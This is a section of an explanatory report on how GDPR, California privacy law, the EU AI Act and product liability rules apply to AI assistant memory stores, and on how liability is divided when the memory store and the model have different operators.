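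### Legal rights over a memory

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to a copy of their personal data, including conclusions a company has drawn about them. The company normally has a month to respond. Users can have false entries corrected, and can have entries erased on several grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as for data the company needs for a legal claim.

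The right to portability is narrower than the right of access. According to The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), it covers data the user provided or the service observed, but not what the service inferred or generated. The user could therefore insist on taking the chat about their son's rash to another service, but probably not the note the assistant inferred from it. They could still get the note through the right of access and transfer it themselves. Stanford HAI wants memory systems to keep users' own statements strictly separate from a model's inferences, which would also make this legal distinction easier to apply.

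The GDPR also requires a company that corrects or erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under this rule, a correction made in a store could reach every assistant that had read the data. The rule probably doesn't help someone who copied a summary from one provider's chat window into another's, because the old provider never sent the data to the new one.

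California gives consumers similar rights against larger companies, which normally have 45 days to respond. These companies must disclose inferences on request, and Loomba and Leong note that inferences used for profiling count as personal information. But the right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer", so a company could argue that it needn't delete a conclusion it reached itself. A user might have more success requesting a correction. California's Delete Act lets people send a single request to all registered data brokers, who have had to act on these requests since August 2026, but it generally doesn't cover an assistant that the user deals with directly.

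Since 2025, California law has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. In principle, this extends the rights to model weights, but developers told the UK regulator that retraining a model to erase someone's data may be impossible in practice.

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

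An ordinary personal assistant may never have to comply. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that the Act classifies systems by intended use, which poorly suits an agent with continuing access to many kinds of data. The words "under their control" also matter if someone else holds the memory, because a model provider can't keep a log that only the store produces. A company that only stores memories may not count as a provider or deployer of an AI system.

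### When the store and the model have different operators

New America's *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of an agent that submits an outdated medical record and causes its user to lose their benefits. Suppose one company stored the record and another ran the model. If the store sent only the old record, the fault lies with the store. If it sent both versions and the model chose the wrong one, as models often did in Murshed's tests, the fault lies mainly with the model, although the store could have held back the old version.

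To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the view that passed between the companies. If both companies keep a signed copy, neither can easily change its account of what happened later. If only one keeps a copy, the other can dispute it. If neither does, the user may be unable to show what happened.

European data protection law spares the user some of this work. If two companies took part in the same unlawful processing and both are partly responsible, the user can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. A company is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. An outdated record could breach the GDPR's accuracy rule, but a bad answer based on accurate data might not breach the GDPR at all.

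Product liability may then apply under a new EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, including a defect in a component that the manufacturer integrated or allowed others to connect. An assistant's maker that built in a partner's memory store would have trouble denying responsibility for the store's defects, but it might avoid liability if a user had connected an unknown pod.

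American law has fewer rules specific to agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent to users should both owe a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own products and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. They could use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. A company that only stores memories is neither of these, so Congress would have to name it separately to apply the same duty to it.

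Such a duty is difficult to apply when so many parties affect the result. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users, and contrasts this range of parties with the law's usual pairing of one agent with one principal. In a law review article, Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability.

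Part of that infrastructure would be a way to identify agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that an agent currently logs in with details its user shared, so a bank or clinic sees only the user. They want each agent to carry a short-lived credential that shows who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to develop such credentials and the FTC to keep a register of trusted agent providers. The draft doesn't yet require registered companies to use the credentials.

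Users who run their own stores may have no one else to hold liable if they enter something false or approve a false entry that an assistant proposed. Stanford HAI warns that portable memory should not shift this risk onto users, and calls for a shared process for correcting errors that have spread between systems. Its report leaves the division of liability to future work.
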